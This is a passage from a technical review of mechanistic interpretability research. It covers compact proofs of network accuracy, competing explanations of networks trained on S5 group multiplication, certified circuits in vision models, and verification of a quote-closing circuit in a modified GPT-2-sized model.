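Gross said that current interpretability work is "horrible" by this standard, though he added that most of it has other aims. Many studies explain a small part of a network on a small part of its data, which hardly shortens a proof about the whole network. They also rarely show that nothing else in the network interferes. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows, where a full account would also have to show that nothing in the body acts as a poison.

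A weakness of this standard is that the score depends heavily on how well someone can bound noise, so a correct interpretation of a noisy network could score low. Gross told Filan that "essentially all" of a typical proof deals with error terms and very little with the algorithm. He responds that bounding the noise is part of explaining why this particular network follows the algorithm. He also said that the methods developed for finding the largest number carried over unchanged to later models. Proof length is therefore most convincing for comparing rival interpretations of the same network, where the noise and the methods are the same.

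Filan also objected that a bound on average accuracy does little to rule out rare disasters. Gross pointed out that these programs divide the inputs into cases and bound each one separately, so they can give dangerous cases more weight without a new method, although the bounds may get much worse. For the four-number model, the cubic proof guarantees the right answer on about 95% of sequences but doesn't rule out errors on the rest.

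Gross doesn't expect proofs about large models, as companies deploy them, to be made more compact except by merging a few nearly identical inputs. He sees more hope if developers retrain a model to fit a partial interpretation, which they might do where the stakes are very high. For most purposes, he would rather have an AI write ordinary software and prove it correct. Filan doubted that this would always be possible. He said that aircraft still have pilots partly because takeoff and landing are hard to automate, and that some important jobs may likewise need a system too messy to prove anything about.

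## Networks that learn group multiplication

Researchers have proposed rival interpretations of one small network, which makes it a good case for using proofs to judge them. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, and Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, both trained it on group multiplication but described different algorithms. Wu and colleagues, whose paper we discussed in the first section, proposed a third account and tried to turn explanations into proofs of accuracy.

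### The task

A permutation of five cards in places 1 to 5 is a rule for rearranging them, such as "swap the cards in places 1 and 2". There are 120 such rules. Carrying out one permutation and then another gives another permutation, called their product. One permutation, the identity, does nothing, and every permutation has an inverse that undoes it. A finite group is a finite set with a product that has these properties and for which (ab)c always equals a(bc). The 120 permutations form the group S5.

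The order matters. If we swap the cards in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, the card that started in place 1 ends up in place 3. In the opposite order, it ends up in place 2. Below, xy means "first y, then x".

The network takes two permutations x and y and gives a score to each of the 120 possible products z. It has one hidden layer, usually of 128 ReLU units. Unit i looks up one number for x and another for y, adds them and applies the ReLU:

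score(z) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

Wu and colleagues trained 100 such networks on 40% of the 14,400 pairs, and on average these got practically all the pairs right.

### Matrices or cosets

A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying two permutations' matrices gives the matrix of their product. For S5, one choice is the 5-by-5 matrices that rearrange a list of five numbers. Rearranging a list doesn't change its sum, so we can restrict these matrices to lists that add up to zero. This gives the four-dimensional "standard" representation, which doesn't split into smaller ones.

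According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and compares the product with each z. To compare them, it multiplies the product by the matrix of z's inverse and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. With 5-by-5 matrices, the trace counts the cards that stay in place, so it is 5 if z = xy and at most 3 otherwise.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When they replaced hidden activations with exact entries of the product matrix, the network's loss (its training error) fell by 70%. They didn't work out in detail how ReLU units could multiply matrices.

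Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for a trivial one-dimensional case. They explain the network with cosets. The 24 permutations that don't move the card in place 5 form a subgroup, because the product of any two of them doesn't move it either. The 24 permutations that move this card to place 2 form a coset of that subgroup, as do the 24 that move it to place 3, and so on. In nearly all the hidden units, the numbers for x and y depended only on which coset of some subgroup the permutation belonged to.

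One such unit helps test whether xy takes the card from place 5 to place 1. Suppose y moves the card in place 5 to place k, and x moves the card in place j to place 1. The unit looks up 6 − 2j for x and 2k − 6 for y, which add up to 2(k − j). The sum is zero exactly when j = k, that is, when xy takes the card from place 5 to place 1. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and the network can rule out every product that takes the card from place 5 to place 1. If the sum is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, just as it does when the sum is zero, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed. Units for all 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place are enough to identify the product.

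Stander and colleagues tested their account by changing the network. Reversing the sign of all the numbers for x, or all those for y, reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, as expected if the ReLU had been discarding useful negative sums.

These results turned out to be weak evidence for cosets. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add numbers modulo 53. These numbers form a group under addition, but because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone. A coset algorithm is therefore impossible, yet every change had the same kind of effect as before.

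### What both accounts left out

Wu and colleagues conclude that both descriptions of the individual units are correct. What was missing was how the units fit together.

In their account of the standard representation, the network gives each place i a number aᵢ, and the five numbers add up to zero. There is a unit for each starting place q and final place p, 25 in all. If y moves the card in place q to place k, and x moves the card in place j to place p, the unit computes

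max(0, aⱼ − aₖ).

The unit described above fits this pattern, with 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 as the five numbers. All 25 units share the same five numbers. An active unit also lowers the score of every z that takes the card from q to p, relative to the other answers.

We can now see why the right answer wins. Let w be the permutation "undo y, then do z, then undo x". Five of the 25 units can count against a given z, one for each card, and adding them up gives

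score(z) = constant − Σₖ max(0, a_{w(k)} − aₖ).

If z = xy, then w is the identity and nothing is subtracted. If the five numbers all differ, any other w moves at least one card to a place with a higher number, which lowers z's score. With the numbers above, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2 points less than the correct one. This margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of x and y because the score depends only on w, a symmetry that Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance.

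The five places correspond to five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and the matrices of the standard representation permute these vectors. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ permute. For four cards, the ρ-set is the four corners of a tetrahedron.

This account also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than another one of the same dimension, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. The smallest ρ-set for the other representation has ten vectors, so a complete circuit for it takes 100 units, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

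### A verifier that doesn't trust the explanation

To test the account, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier that takes a network's weights together with an interpretation, which labels each unit with its representation and its ρ-set. It works as follows:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the interpretation exactly. Check that the vectors really form ρ-sets, that the units for each one share the same numbers aᵢ, and that every pair of vectors has equal weight.
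2. Compute the idealized network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. Because of the symmetry, running it on a single input is enough.
3. For each input, bound how much of this lead the real network could lose through its differences from the idealized one.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible loss. Their share of all inputs is the proved accuracy.

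Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 2 in the idealized network. If a wrong answer can score at most 0.8 more in the real network, and the right answer at most 0.5 less, the right answer still leads by at least 0.7. If the wrong answer could score 1.8 more, the verifier would not count the input as correct, even though the real network might get it right.

The third step saves time because it doesn't compute all 120 scores for each pair. The verifier calculates the hidden units' values in both networks and combines the size of the differences between them with the size of the output weights. It still goes through every pair of inputs, but its running time grows with the square of the group's size, while that of brute force grows with the cube.

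A false interpretation can't inflate the result, because the verifier uses it only to build the idealized network, then computes that network's margin and its distance from the real weights. An interpretation that describes a different network that performs very well would give a large margin, but the distance would also be large. If the labels are inconsistent, the checks in the first step fail and the verifier can't use the symmetry argument.

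This also makes it safe to search for a good interpretation. The program that labels the units relies on a clustering step that Wu and colleagues describe as fragile, so they ran the program several times for each network and kept the labels with the highest bound. Every run gives a valid lower bound, so the highest one is also valid, whereas picking the best of several runs in a statistical test would bias the result. As in the previous section, the guarantee ignores rounding errors, and the time spent finding the labels isn't counted.

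### Results for S5

The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds that brute force took. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The average lower bound on accuracy across all 100 was 50.4%, because most of the bounds were either close to 100% or exactly 0%.

Wu and colleagues also built a verifier for the coset account. It averages each unit's numbers over the cosets and uses the worst case for whatever the account doesn't specify. The idealized networks had positive margins, but the possible loss always exceeded them, so the proved accuracy was 0% for every network. The coset account doesn't include the constants c(z), which are large in practice, so Wu and colleagues also tried networks trained without them, but the bounds were still 0%.

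They didn't build a separate verifier for the account of Chughtai and colleagues. That account treats the ReLU step as a black box, which leaves few ways to prove anything about the step other than running it on every input.

The successful proofs are strong evidence for ρ-sets in those 45 networks, because they show that the real scores stay close enough to the idealized ones to preserve the right answer. The theorem itself is only about accuracy, which brute force can establish in about two seconds. The coset verifier's failure is much weaker evidence against the coset explanation. To verify an informal explanation, someone has to translate it into a program, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their pessimistic assumptions about cosets may have been stronger than necessary. They were also testing a rival to their own explanation, and a defender of cosets might have found a better translation.

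Bounds on accuracy also don't measure how confident a network is in its answers. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt the method to bound the loss, which does depend on confidence, but got no meaningful results.

### The networks without a proof

On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the ρ-set account, and their bounds averaged about 0%. The other 55 averaged 91.7%. Wu and colleagues found two kinds of deviation:

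- In some networks, the units don't share the same numbers aᵢ, so the symmetry argument fails. These networks tend to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training got stuck in a poor solution.
- In others, units for some pairs of vectors are missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum with fewer terms.

The individual units of these networks still fit both earlier descriptions, so someone who checked only the units would have concluded that all 100 networks use the same algorithm. Wu and colleagues looked further because the proofs failed. They reasonably count this as a success for compact proofs, although they had to examine the weights to find out what was wrong, since the bound of 0% didn't show it.

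The account fits some other groups less well. It failed for 48% of the networks trained on permutations of four cards, and for 78% of those trained on A5, the 60 permutations of five cards that can be made with an even number of swaps.

### Modular addition in linear time

Addition modulo a prime is also group multiplication, and its representations are rotations, which is why waves appear in these networks. The MLP layer from the previous section approximates an integral, and Yip and colleagues bounded the error of that approximation. Their bound adds two errors, one from replacing a curve with rectangles and one from output phases that aren't exactly twice the input phases. The table compares the bound with the true error for the four frequencies in their main network. Both are given as percentages of the integral's average size.

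| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

All four bounds are below 100%, but they are roughly 11 to 16 times the true error. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks and found that in 100 of them, each unit's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. In these 100 networks, the true errors were below 10% for most frequencies, and the median bound on the rectangles' error was 47%.

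The proof covers only part of what the layer does. The contribution of each frequency k is multiplied by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, where a and b are the numbers to be added. For some pairs this factor is close to zero, and the frequency then hardly separates the right answer from the wrong ones. Yip and colleagues found that most units also contain a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which helps separate them in exactly these cases. They support this with a calculation and measurements, but the error bound doesn't include the weaker wave.

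Two later papers prove that idealized networks can add correctly. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) shows that the accuracy of three designs built from cosine and square waves almost surely becomes perfect as the number of hidden units grows without limit. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for cosine weights with random phases. In terms of the verifier above, these theorems show that an idealized network has a margin, but they guarantee nothing about trained networks because they don't bound the distance between the idealized network and any trained one.

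### Axioms checked on samples

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) state axioms that a valid interpretation should satisfy, then estimate from test data how often a network violates them.

Palumbo and colleagues modelled the axioms on abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by running them on simplified values. For example, an analysis might track only whether each number is positive or negative, and its conclusions hold for every number with that sign. They divide the network and its interpretation into matching steps. One function translates the network's activations into the interpretation's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Each axiom allows violations with probability at most ε.

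| | Run the interpretation from the start | Run one step of it on the network's own previous state |
|---|---|---|
| The internal symbols match | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 |
| The final output stays the same when the result replaces the network's activations | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |

Axioms 1 and 3 are included because small errors in separate steps can build up. Two further axioms concern whether one could compile the interpretation back into a network with the same structure, or even the same weights. Palumbo and colleagues leave these two axioms for future work.

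The main example is a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. The input is a formula made up of ten conditions, such as "A or not B", and the transformer decides whether some choice of true and false for five variables satisfies them all. It is right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to the interpretation, the first layer reads the conditions, and 34 hidden units in the second layer respond to formulas that particular choices of true and false satisfy. If any of these units is active, the answer is "satisfiable".

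For the first layer, the symbols matched on all 80,000 test formulas, so the mismatch rate is below 0.004% with 95% confidence. Replacing the first layer's activations with the interpretation's version still changed the final answer for up to 4.2% of formulas.

Palumbo and colleagues described the hidden units in two ways. In the simple description, a unit is active if any choice on a certain list satisfies the formula. The more complicated description uses a decision tree for each unit.

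| Description | Wrong about the hidden units | Changes the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | up to 30.9% | up to 0.3% |
| Decision trees | up to 18.2% | up to 1.3% |

Someone who compared only final answers would choose the simple lists, even though they describe what happens inside the network less well. This is a good reason to test the internal steps too.

Almost all the evidence that the interpretation fits the network comes from tests on samples. The exception is a worst-case lower bound, which Palumbo and colleagues derived from the weights, on the first layer's attention to the condition it is processing. They also used Z3, a logic solver, to check whether their descriptions of the hidden units would classify every possible formula correctly, but this check didn't cover whether the descriptions match the network.

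The results also depend on how the analyst translates between activations and symbols. Palumbo and colleagues tested an earlier interpretation of a transformer that adds modulo 113 against the axioms and found no violations, which puts ε below 0.034%. But for the middle step, they had counted two internal states as equal whenever they led to the same later results. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the states failed to match on nearly every input.

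That transformer has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so checking all of them would have turned the estimates into proofs, apart from rounding errors. The 2-SAT transformer has up to 10²⁰ possible inputs, so a proof for it would need a shorter argument than checking each one, probably one that bounds the attention and the hidden units separately.

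## Circuits in vision networks, certified over continuous inputs

The proofs in the last two sections depended on people working out a network's algorithm by hand. A circuit explains less, because it identifies the parts of a network that produce a behaviour without describing what they compute, but a program can find and check one without human help. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to find circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the full network's for every image in a region around a few examples.

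### Input robustness and patching robustness

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.6), and its output is a + 10b. A proposed circuit contains only a, with b patched to zero. At x = 0.5, the circuit and the network both output 0.5. At x = 0.7, the circuit outputs 0.7 and the network outputs 1.7. If the two outputs may differ by at most 0.5, the circuit is close enough for every input within 0.1 of x = 0.5, but not for every input within 0.2.

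Hadad and colleagues call a circuit C *input-robust* if its output stays within δ of the network's output throughout a region Z:

for every z in Z: |f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ.

The region contains every image within distance ε of at least one chosen example. The components outside the circuit keep fixed values, usually zero, throughout the region.

Because zero can be an unrealistic patch, Hadad and colleagues also define a second property. A circuit is *patching-robust* if it stays within the tolerance on each example x when the other components take the values they would have on any image in the region:

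for every z in Z: |f_C(x, other components as on z) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

In the small network, b lies between 0 and 0.1 for inputs within 0.2 of 0.5. Patching b with 0.1 raises the circuit's output at x = 0.5 from 0.5 to 1.5, so the circuit isn't patching-robust over that region.

### Joining the circuit to the network

To check either property, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network. For input robustness, both parts receive the same image. The joined MNIST network has 20 outputs instead of 10, and the verifier searches the region for an image on which the two scores for the correct class differ by more than δ.

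Sharing the input makes the bounds much tighter. In the small network, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so do the circuit's output and the network's output. Bounding them separately shows only that they differ by at most 0.2. In the joined network, a appears in both parts and cancels out, leaving a difference of 10b, which is exactly zero because b is zero in this region.

For patching robustness, the full network takes any image z in the region as input, while the copy of the circuit takes the fixed example x. Extra connections carry the missing components' values from the full network into the copy. A version with three parts checks both properties at once.

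To find a circuit, the program applies the deletion algorithm to components instead of features, working from the last layer to the first.

### Results on four small networks

The MNIST network is fully connected, and its components are 34 units in layers of 13, 11 and 10. (Hadad and colleagues also give the total as 31, but the layers add up to 34.) The other three networks are convolutional, and their components are filters, small grids of weights that a network applies at every position in an image. TaxiNet is a dataset of synthetic runway images, from which the network predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft.

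Each search used three images, which for the classifiers all came from a single class. The table compares searches that used the verifier with searches that checked agreement only on those three images. Sizes and times are averages over at least 100 searches.

| Dataset | Components | Radius | Tolerance | Sampled circuits: size, time | Sampled circuits that are robust | Certified circuits: size, time |
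|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 units | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6, 0.3 s | 19.2% | 15.8, 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9, 0.1 s | 27.6% | 29.6, 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5, 0.2 s | 46.5% | 19.2, 50 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8, 3 min |

All the certified circuits are robust because the program makes only removals that the verifier can prove safe. More surprisingly, they are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. On MNIST with a radius of 0.005, a certified circuit typically contained nearly everything in the sampled one plus two or three more units.

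The sampled circuits only had to pass a weak test. A search that also attacked each candidate circuit with altered images would probably have rejected many of the bad ones, using a fraction of the verifier's compute.

The certified circuits grow quickly with the radius. They contained 28.8 of the 34 units on MNIST at a radius of 0.05, and 7.9 of the 8 filters on TaxiNet at a radius of 0.01. A circuit that includes almost the whole network explains very little. The GTSRB radius of 0.001, like the equally small CIFAR-10 radius discussed earlier, is probably too small to include any other image that an ordinary file could store.

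The main test also restricts only the correct class's score. A circuit can keep that score within 2 of the network's and still give a different label, because the test doesn't limit the other scores. Hadad and colleagues tried a more direct requirement on MNIST, that the correct class keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. Under this requirement, the sampled circuits averaged 5.2 units and 73% were robust, while the certified ones averaged 12.0 units. How often sampling fails therefore depends heavily on how agreement is defined.

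Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values passed the verifier's check for patching robustness, depending on the dataset and the patch. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which were 31% of the total on CIFAR-10. Certified searches took from 3 minutes on TaxiNet to 90 minutes on CIFAR-10, where the circuits kept 66 of the 72 filters.

On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than those found with zero-patching, at 17 units compared with 20. The difference is less impressive than it sounds because the patches come from images very close to the example and hardly change anything, whereas zero can be far from a unit's usual value. At a radius of zero, each missing component gets back exactly the value it had, so even an empty circuit passes. In one run of a later experiment, which required both kinds of robustness, the program did return an empty circuit.

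### Four kinds of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal, and illustrate them with the toy network from the first section, given here in full. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

| v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ xor x₂ | x₁ xor x₂ | 0 |

The output is the exclusive-or (xor) of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Equal components cancel in pairs, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. Removing a component means setting it to 0, and a circuit works if it outputs x₂ for all four inputs.

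| Kind | Requirement for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is such that removing it breaks the circuit | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Smallest | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Each requirement is stronger than the one above it. The full network is only quasi-minimal, because v₆ does nothing. The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is not subset-minimal, because v₂ and v₃ can go together. The circuit v₂, v₄ is subset-minimal, since x₁ xor (x₁ xor x₂) is x₂ and neither component works alone, but v₁ does the same job with one component. (Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but that circuit is locally minimal too.)

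Stronger guarantees take more checks. For the 34 units of the MNIST network, the binary search described in the section on comparing model classes finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 6 checks. A single pass through all the units takes 34 checks. Repeating the pass until no more units can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit and takes at most 595 checks.

None of these searches is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit. In the toy network, removing components one at a time in any order ends with v₁ to v₅, because removing any of those five either removes v₁ or leaves another component without its partner. The program stops at five components, although one would be enough. ReLU networks can have the same problem. If the output is max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x, with each term computed by a separate component, removing any one term changes the output, but the last term alone is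 enough.

### When adding components can't do harm

A test is monotonic if every circuit that contains a passing circuit also passes. If the test were monotonic, checking single removals would be enough to show that a circuit is subset-minimal, as it is for input features, and one pass would find such a circuit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic under three conditions:

- The circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust at the same time.
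- The region that supplies the patches must include the region of inputs.
- If some components take their values from one image in the patching region and others from another, a single image in that region must produce the same combination.

The certificate already covers every value that a component outside the circuit could take in the region. Adding the component to the circuit gives it one of those values, so there is no new case to check.

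The last condition is very hard to meet. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1. Two units, a and b, both copy x, and a third computes the output, c = max(0, a − b), which is always 0. A circuit with no components passes, because c gets a patch of 0. Adding a and c but not b breaks the circuit, because a can take the value 1 from the actual input while b gets a patch of 0 from another input, which makes the output 1.

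In a network with several layers, the values in one layer determine those in the next, so first-layer values from one image and second-layer values from another almost never occur together. The theorem therefore probably doesn't cover the trained networks in the experiments. The circuits found in these networks still provably agree with them, but may contain more components than necessary.

### Blocking sets

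A *blocking set* is a group of components of which every working circuit must contain at least one. If the test is monotonic, the smallest circuits are therefore the smallest hitting sets of the blocking sets, just as sufficient explanations are hitting sets of contrastive ones.

Finding all the blocking sets takes too long, but a few of them give a lower bound on the size of the smallest working circuit. Suppose the program has found the blocking sets {p}, {q, r} and {q, s}. The smallest set that hits all three is {p, q}, so no working circuit has fewer than two components. The program then tests {p, q}. If {p, q} works, it is a smallest circuit. If it doesn't, it must miss another blocking set, such as {r, s}. Adding {r, s} to the list raises the bound to three.

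To find blocking sets, the program removes a group of components from the full network and checks whether the rest still passes the test. Hadad and colleagues did this for groups of up to three units in the MNIST network. There are 6,579 such groups, and each image took thousands of queries, which they ran 14 at a time. In some runs, the circuit from the one-pass search was the same size as the bound, and in others the hitting set passed the test.

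These results prove that a circuit is smallest only if the test is monotonic. In the toy network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network, so the program would count each of them as a blocking set and report a lower bound of five. The one-pass search also returns five components, so the two methods would agree even though the smallest circuit has one component. Hadad and colleagues observed that no circuit was smaller than its bound, but this example shows that the circuit and the bound can both be too large.

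### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods with guarantees like these currently work only on small models because verification is hard to scale. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) handles much larger models by proving something else. Its method covers ResNet-101, an image classifier with 3,840 candidate channels, and GPT-2 Small, where the components are 32,491 connections between parts of the network.

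They start from a common complaint about circuits. A program that looks for the "crocodile" circuit uses a set of crocodile pictures, and swapping a few of these for others can produce a different circuit. Anani and colleagues take any such program and make its choices stable:

1. Delete each example at random with probability p. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they use 50 images per class and p = 0.6, which leaves about 20.
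2. Run the program on what remains and record which components it picks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Include a component if the program picks it in more than a share τ of all possible random deletions, and exclude it if the program leaves it out in more than that share. They use τ = 0.95 for ImageNet. A statistical test on the 1,000 runs decides whether the evidence is strong enough. If it isn't, the method abstains, and the component stays out of the circuit.

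The guarantee holds because replacing one image can change at most 40% of the votes. In the other 60% of the random deletions, that image is removed anyway, so the program receives the same examples as before and makes the same choices. A component that had 96% of the votes therefore keeps at least 56%, which is still a majority.

With r changes, the probability that all the changed examples disappear is pʳ, so a component's share of the votes can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. It keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives

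r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

For ImageNet, this allows one change. For GPT-2, Anani and colleagues delete up to 99% of the examples, which allows as many as 59 changes. With 100 prompts per task, each run then uses one prompt on average, so a component wins the vote only if it is important for almost any prompt.

The proof in *Certified Circuits* shows only that a component would keep its majority after the changes, which is weaker than the theorem's statement that the method would make the same decision about it. If a component's share of the votes fell from 96% to 56%, it would keep its majority but miss the required 95%, so the method would abstain and the component would drop out of the circuit. The guarantee also holds only with 99.9% confidence, because the vote shares are estimates.

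### Why stability doesn't imply agreement

That calculation doesn't use the network's output. A program that ignored the examples and always returned the same randomly chosen components would be perfectly stable, even if its circuit matched the network badly.

The experiments show how much the two properties can differ. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because standard classifiers get them wrong, the full ResNet-101 classifies 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits disagree with the network on at least 87% of the images. Anani and colleagues present this as a strength because they want circuits that capture the concept itself, but it means the circuits fail to explain what the network does with those images.

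It also isn't clear that the circuits capture the concept. Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images assigned to its own class, so a crocodile circuit that predicted "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. The circuits still scored 98% on ImageNet-O, whose images show objects outside ImageNet's classes, which suggests that many of them favour their own class whatever the image shows.

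The results on GPT-2 are easier to interpret. One task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna". The certified circuit and the ordinary one both got every test prompt right, but the certified circuit used 13% of the connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary one. This is good evidence that voting removes unnecessary components, though it comes from tests on samples.

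The method adds little computing time because the program scores each image once and reuses the scores in all 1,000 runs. Finding a circuit for one ImageNet class takes 2.4 seconds instead of 1.0. In principle, voting over circuits found with a verifier could combine the two guarantees. But verification results for one set of images can't be reused for another as the scores can, and a thousand MNIST searches of ten minutes each would take about a week.

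### Other certificates for language models

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) does measure a circuit's agreement with the model, giving confidence intervals for the average over a stated distribution of inputs and patches. The intervals remain valid even if researchers watch the results come in and decide when to stop. Asiaee applies the method to GPT-2 Small circuits for the same sentence-completion task. Because the intervals cover only the average, they can't rule out rare but large disagreements.

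Ladner and Althoff come closer to the method of Hadad and colleagues. They also build a joined network that outputs a difference, in their case between part of a language model and an interpretable stand-in. Current verifiers can't carry a region of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time, over a region they build from that layer's values on altered sentences. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proved difference by about 90%.

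In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove claims about single attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They studied two first-layer heads that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated names. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, they checked whether each head's strongest attention stays on the same token when the numbers that represent the sentence all shift slightly. With shifts of up to 0.0005, they could certify this for one head on all 60 sentences and for the other on only one. The second head had shown the expected attention on only 36 of the original sentences, so there was already some sign, without certification, that it was less reliable.

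Even shifts two to four times as large cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so these regions contain no other sentence. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from samples and add a safety margin, which makes those results weaker than proofs.

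## A quote-closing circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

Each language-model certificate in the previous section covered a single layer or attention head. Somani proved claims about a complete path through a model the size of GPT-2 Small, from the prompt to the choice of the next token, but he had to rebuild part of the model first.

The model's task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it in the prompt. The proofs cover only which of the two marks gets the higher score, so they would still hold if some third token outscored both.

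### Four properties

Somani compares a circuit C with a reference program P, which returns the mark that matches the opening one. For a declared list D of prompts, he checks four properties:

- Agreement: C and P make the same decision on every prompt in D.
- Invariance: C makes the same decision on both prompts of each declared pair, where the two differ only in ways that shouldn't matter.
- Necessity: for each edge (connection) in C, there is a prompt in D on which deleting that edge changes the decision.
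- Robustness: on every prompt in D, the decision stays the same if C's final vector changes by at most ε.

Invariance follows from agreement whenever P gives both prompts in a pair the same answer, so the second property adds little to the first.

The model multiplies the final vector by fixed weights to get a score for each token. The correct quotation mark's lead over the wrong one is therefore a linear function of this vector, which makes robustness easy to calculate. If the lead is 3, and a change of size 1 to the vector can reduce the lead by at most 200, then no change smaller than 0.015 can flip the decision.

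### Parts that a solver can handle

Somani uses an SMT solver, a program that combines logic with arithmetic. These solvers work best on formulas made of sums, multiplication by constants, and case distinctions like max(0, x). GPT-2 uses other operations in four places.

| Part of GPT-2 | Difficulty for a solver | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights | Exponentials | Sparsemax |
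| GELU, the activation function in MLP layers | A smooth curve | LeakyReLU, made of two straight lines |
| LayerNorm, which rescales each vector | Division by a number that depends on the input | BandNorm, or division by a constant |
| Query-key products, which give the attention scores | Multiplication of two quantities that both depend on the input | A program that selects tokens |

Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The amount is set so that the resulting weights add up to 1. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, sparsemax subtracts 1.25, which gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax gives about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 for the same scores. Once we know which sparsemax weights are zero, the others are linear functions of the scores.

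LayerNorm was harder to replace. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries, which is linear, then divides by their standard deviation, which is not. Several simple substitutes made training diverge. The best substitute was BandNorm, which keeps the totals of the positive and negative entries each within fixed limits. In models the size of GPT-2 Small, sparsemax alone raised the loss on web text from 3.134 to 3.197, and BandNorm alone raised it to 3.318.

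Removing LayerNorm after training harms performance much less. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They divided by a constant, the average standard deviation. Making the change everywhere at once ruins a model, so they replaced one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model a little after each step. On web text, the final losses were only 0.01 to 0.07 higher than those of models that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

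An average can hide rare failures, though. On The Pile, another collection of text, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130, while its median loss hardly changed. Baroni and colleagues attribute the rise to a very few texts on which the model is extremely overconfident.

Somani used the same approach on a model that already had sparsemax and LeakyReLU. After 5,000 more training steps, the model had no LayerNorm and its loss was only 0.0087 higher.

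None of these changes removes the query-key products. Somani removes them by letting a small program decide which tokens a head attends to, using rules about the tokens' identities and positions. The attention weights are then constants for any given prompt.

### The 8,000-parameter model

Somani first tried this method on a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. He trained it to close quotations and match bracket types until it made no errors on either task. The solver verified all four properties for both circuits. Somani points out that there were only 128 inputs, so running the model on all of them would have been enough to establish agreement.

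Robustness was harder to prove with BandNorm, which is linear only within certain regions. The verifier first has to prove that a change to the final vector doesn't cross into another region. In one retrained model, half the inputs for each task lay close to a boundary. Somani found no change that flipped a decision on those inputs, but the verifier couldn't rule one out and returned "unknown". For a model without normalization, the verifier proved robustness directly.

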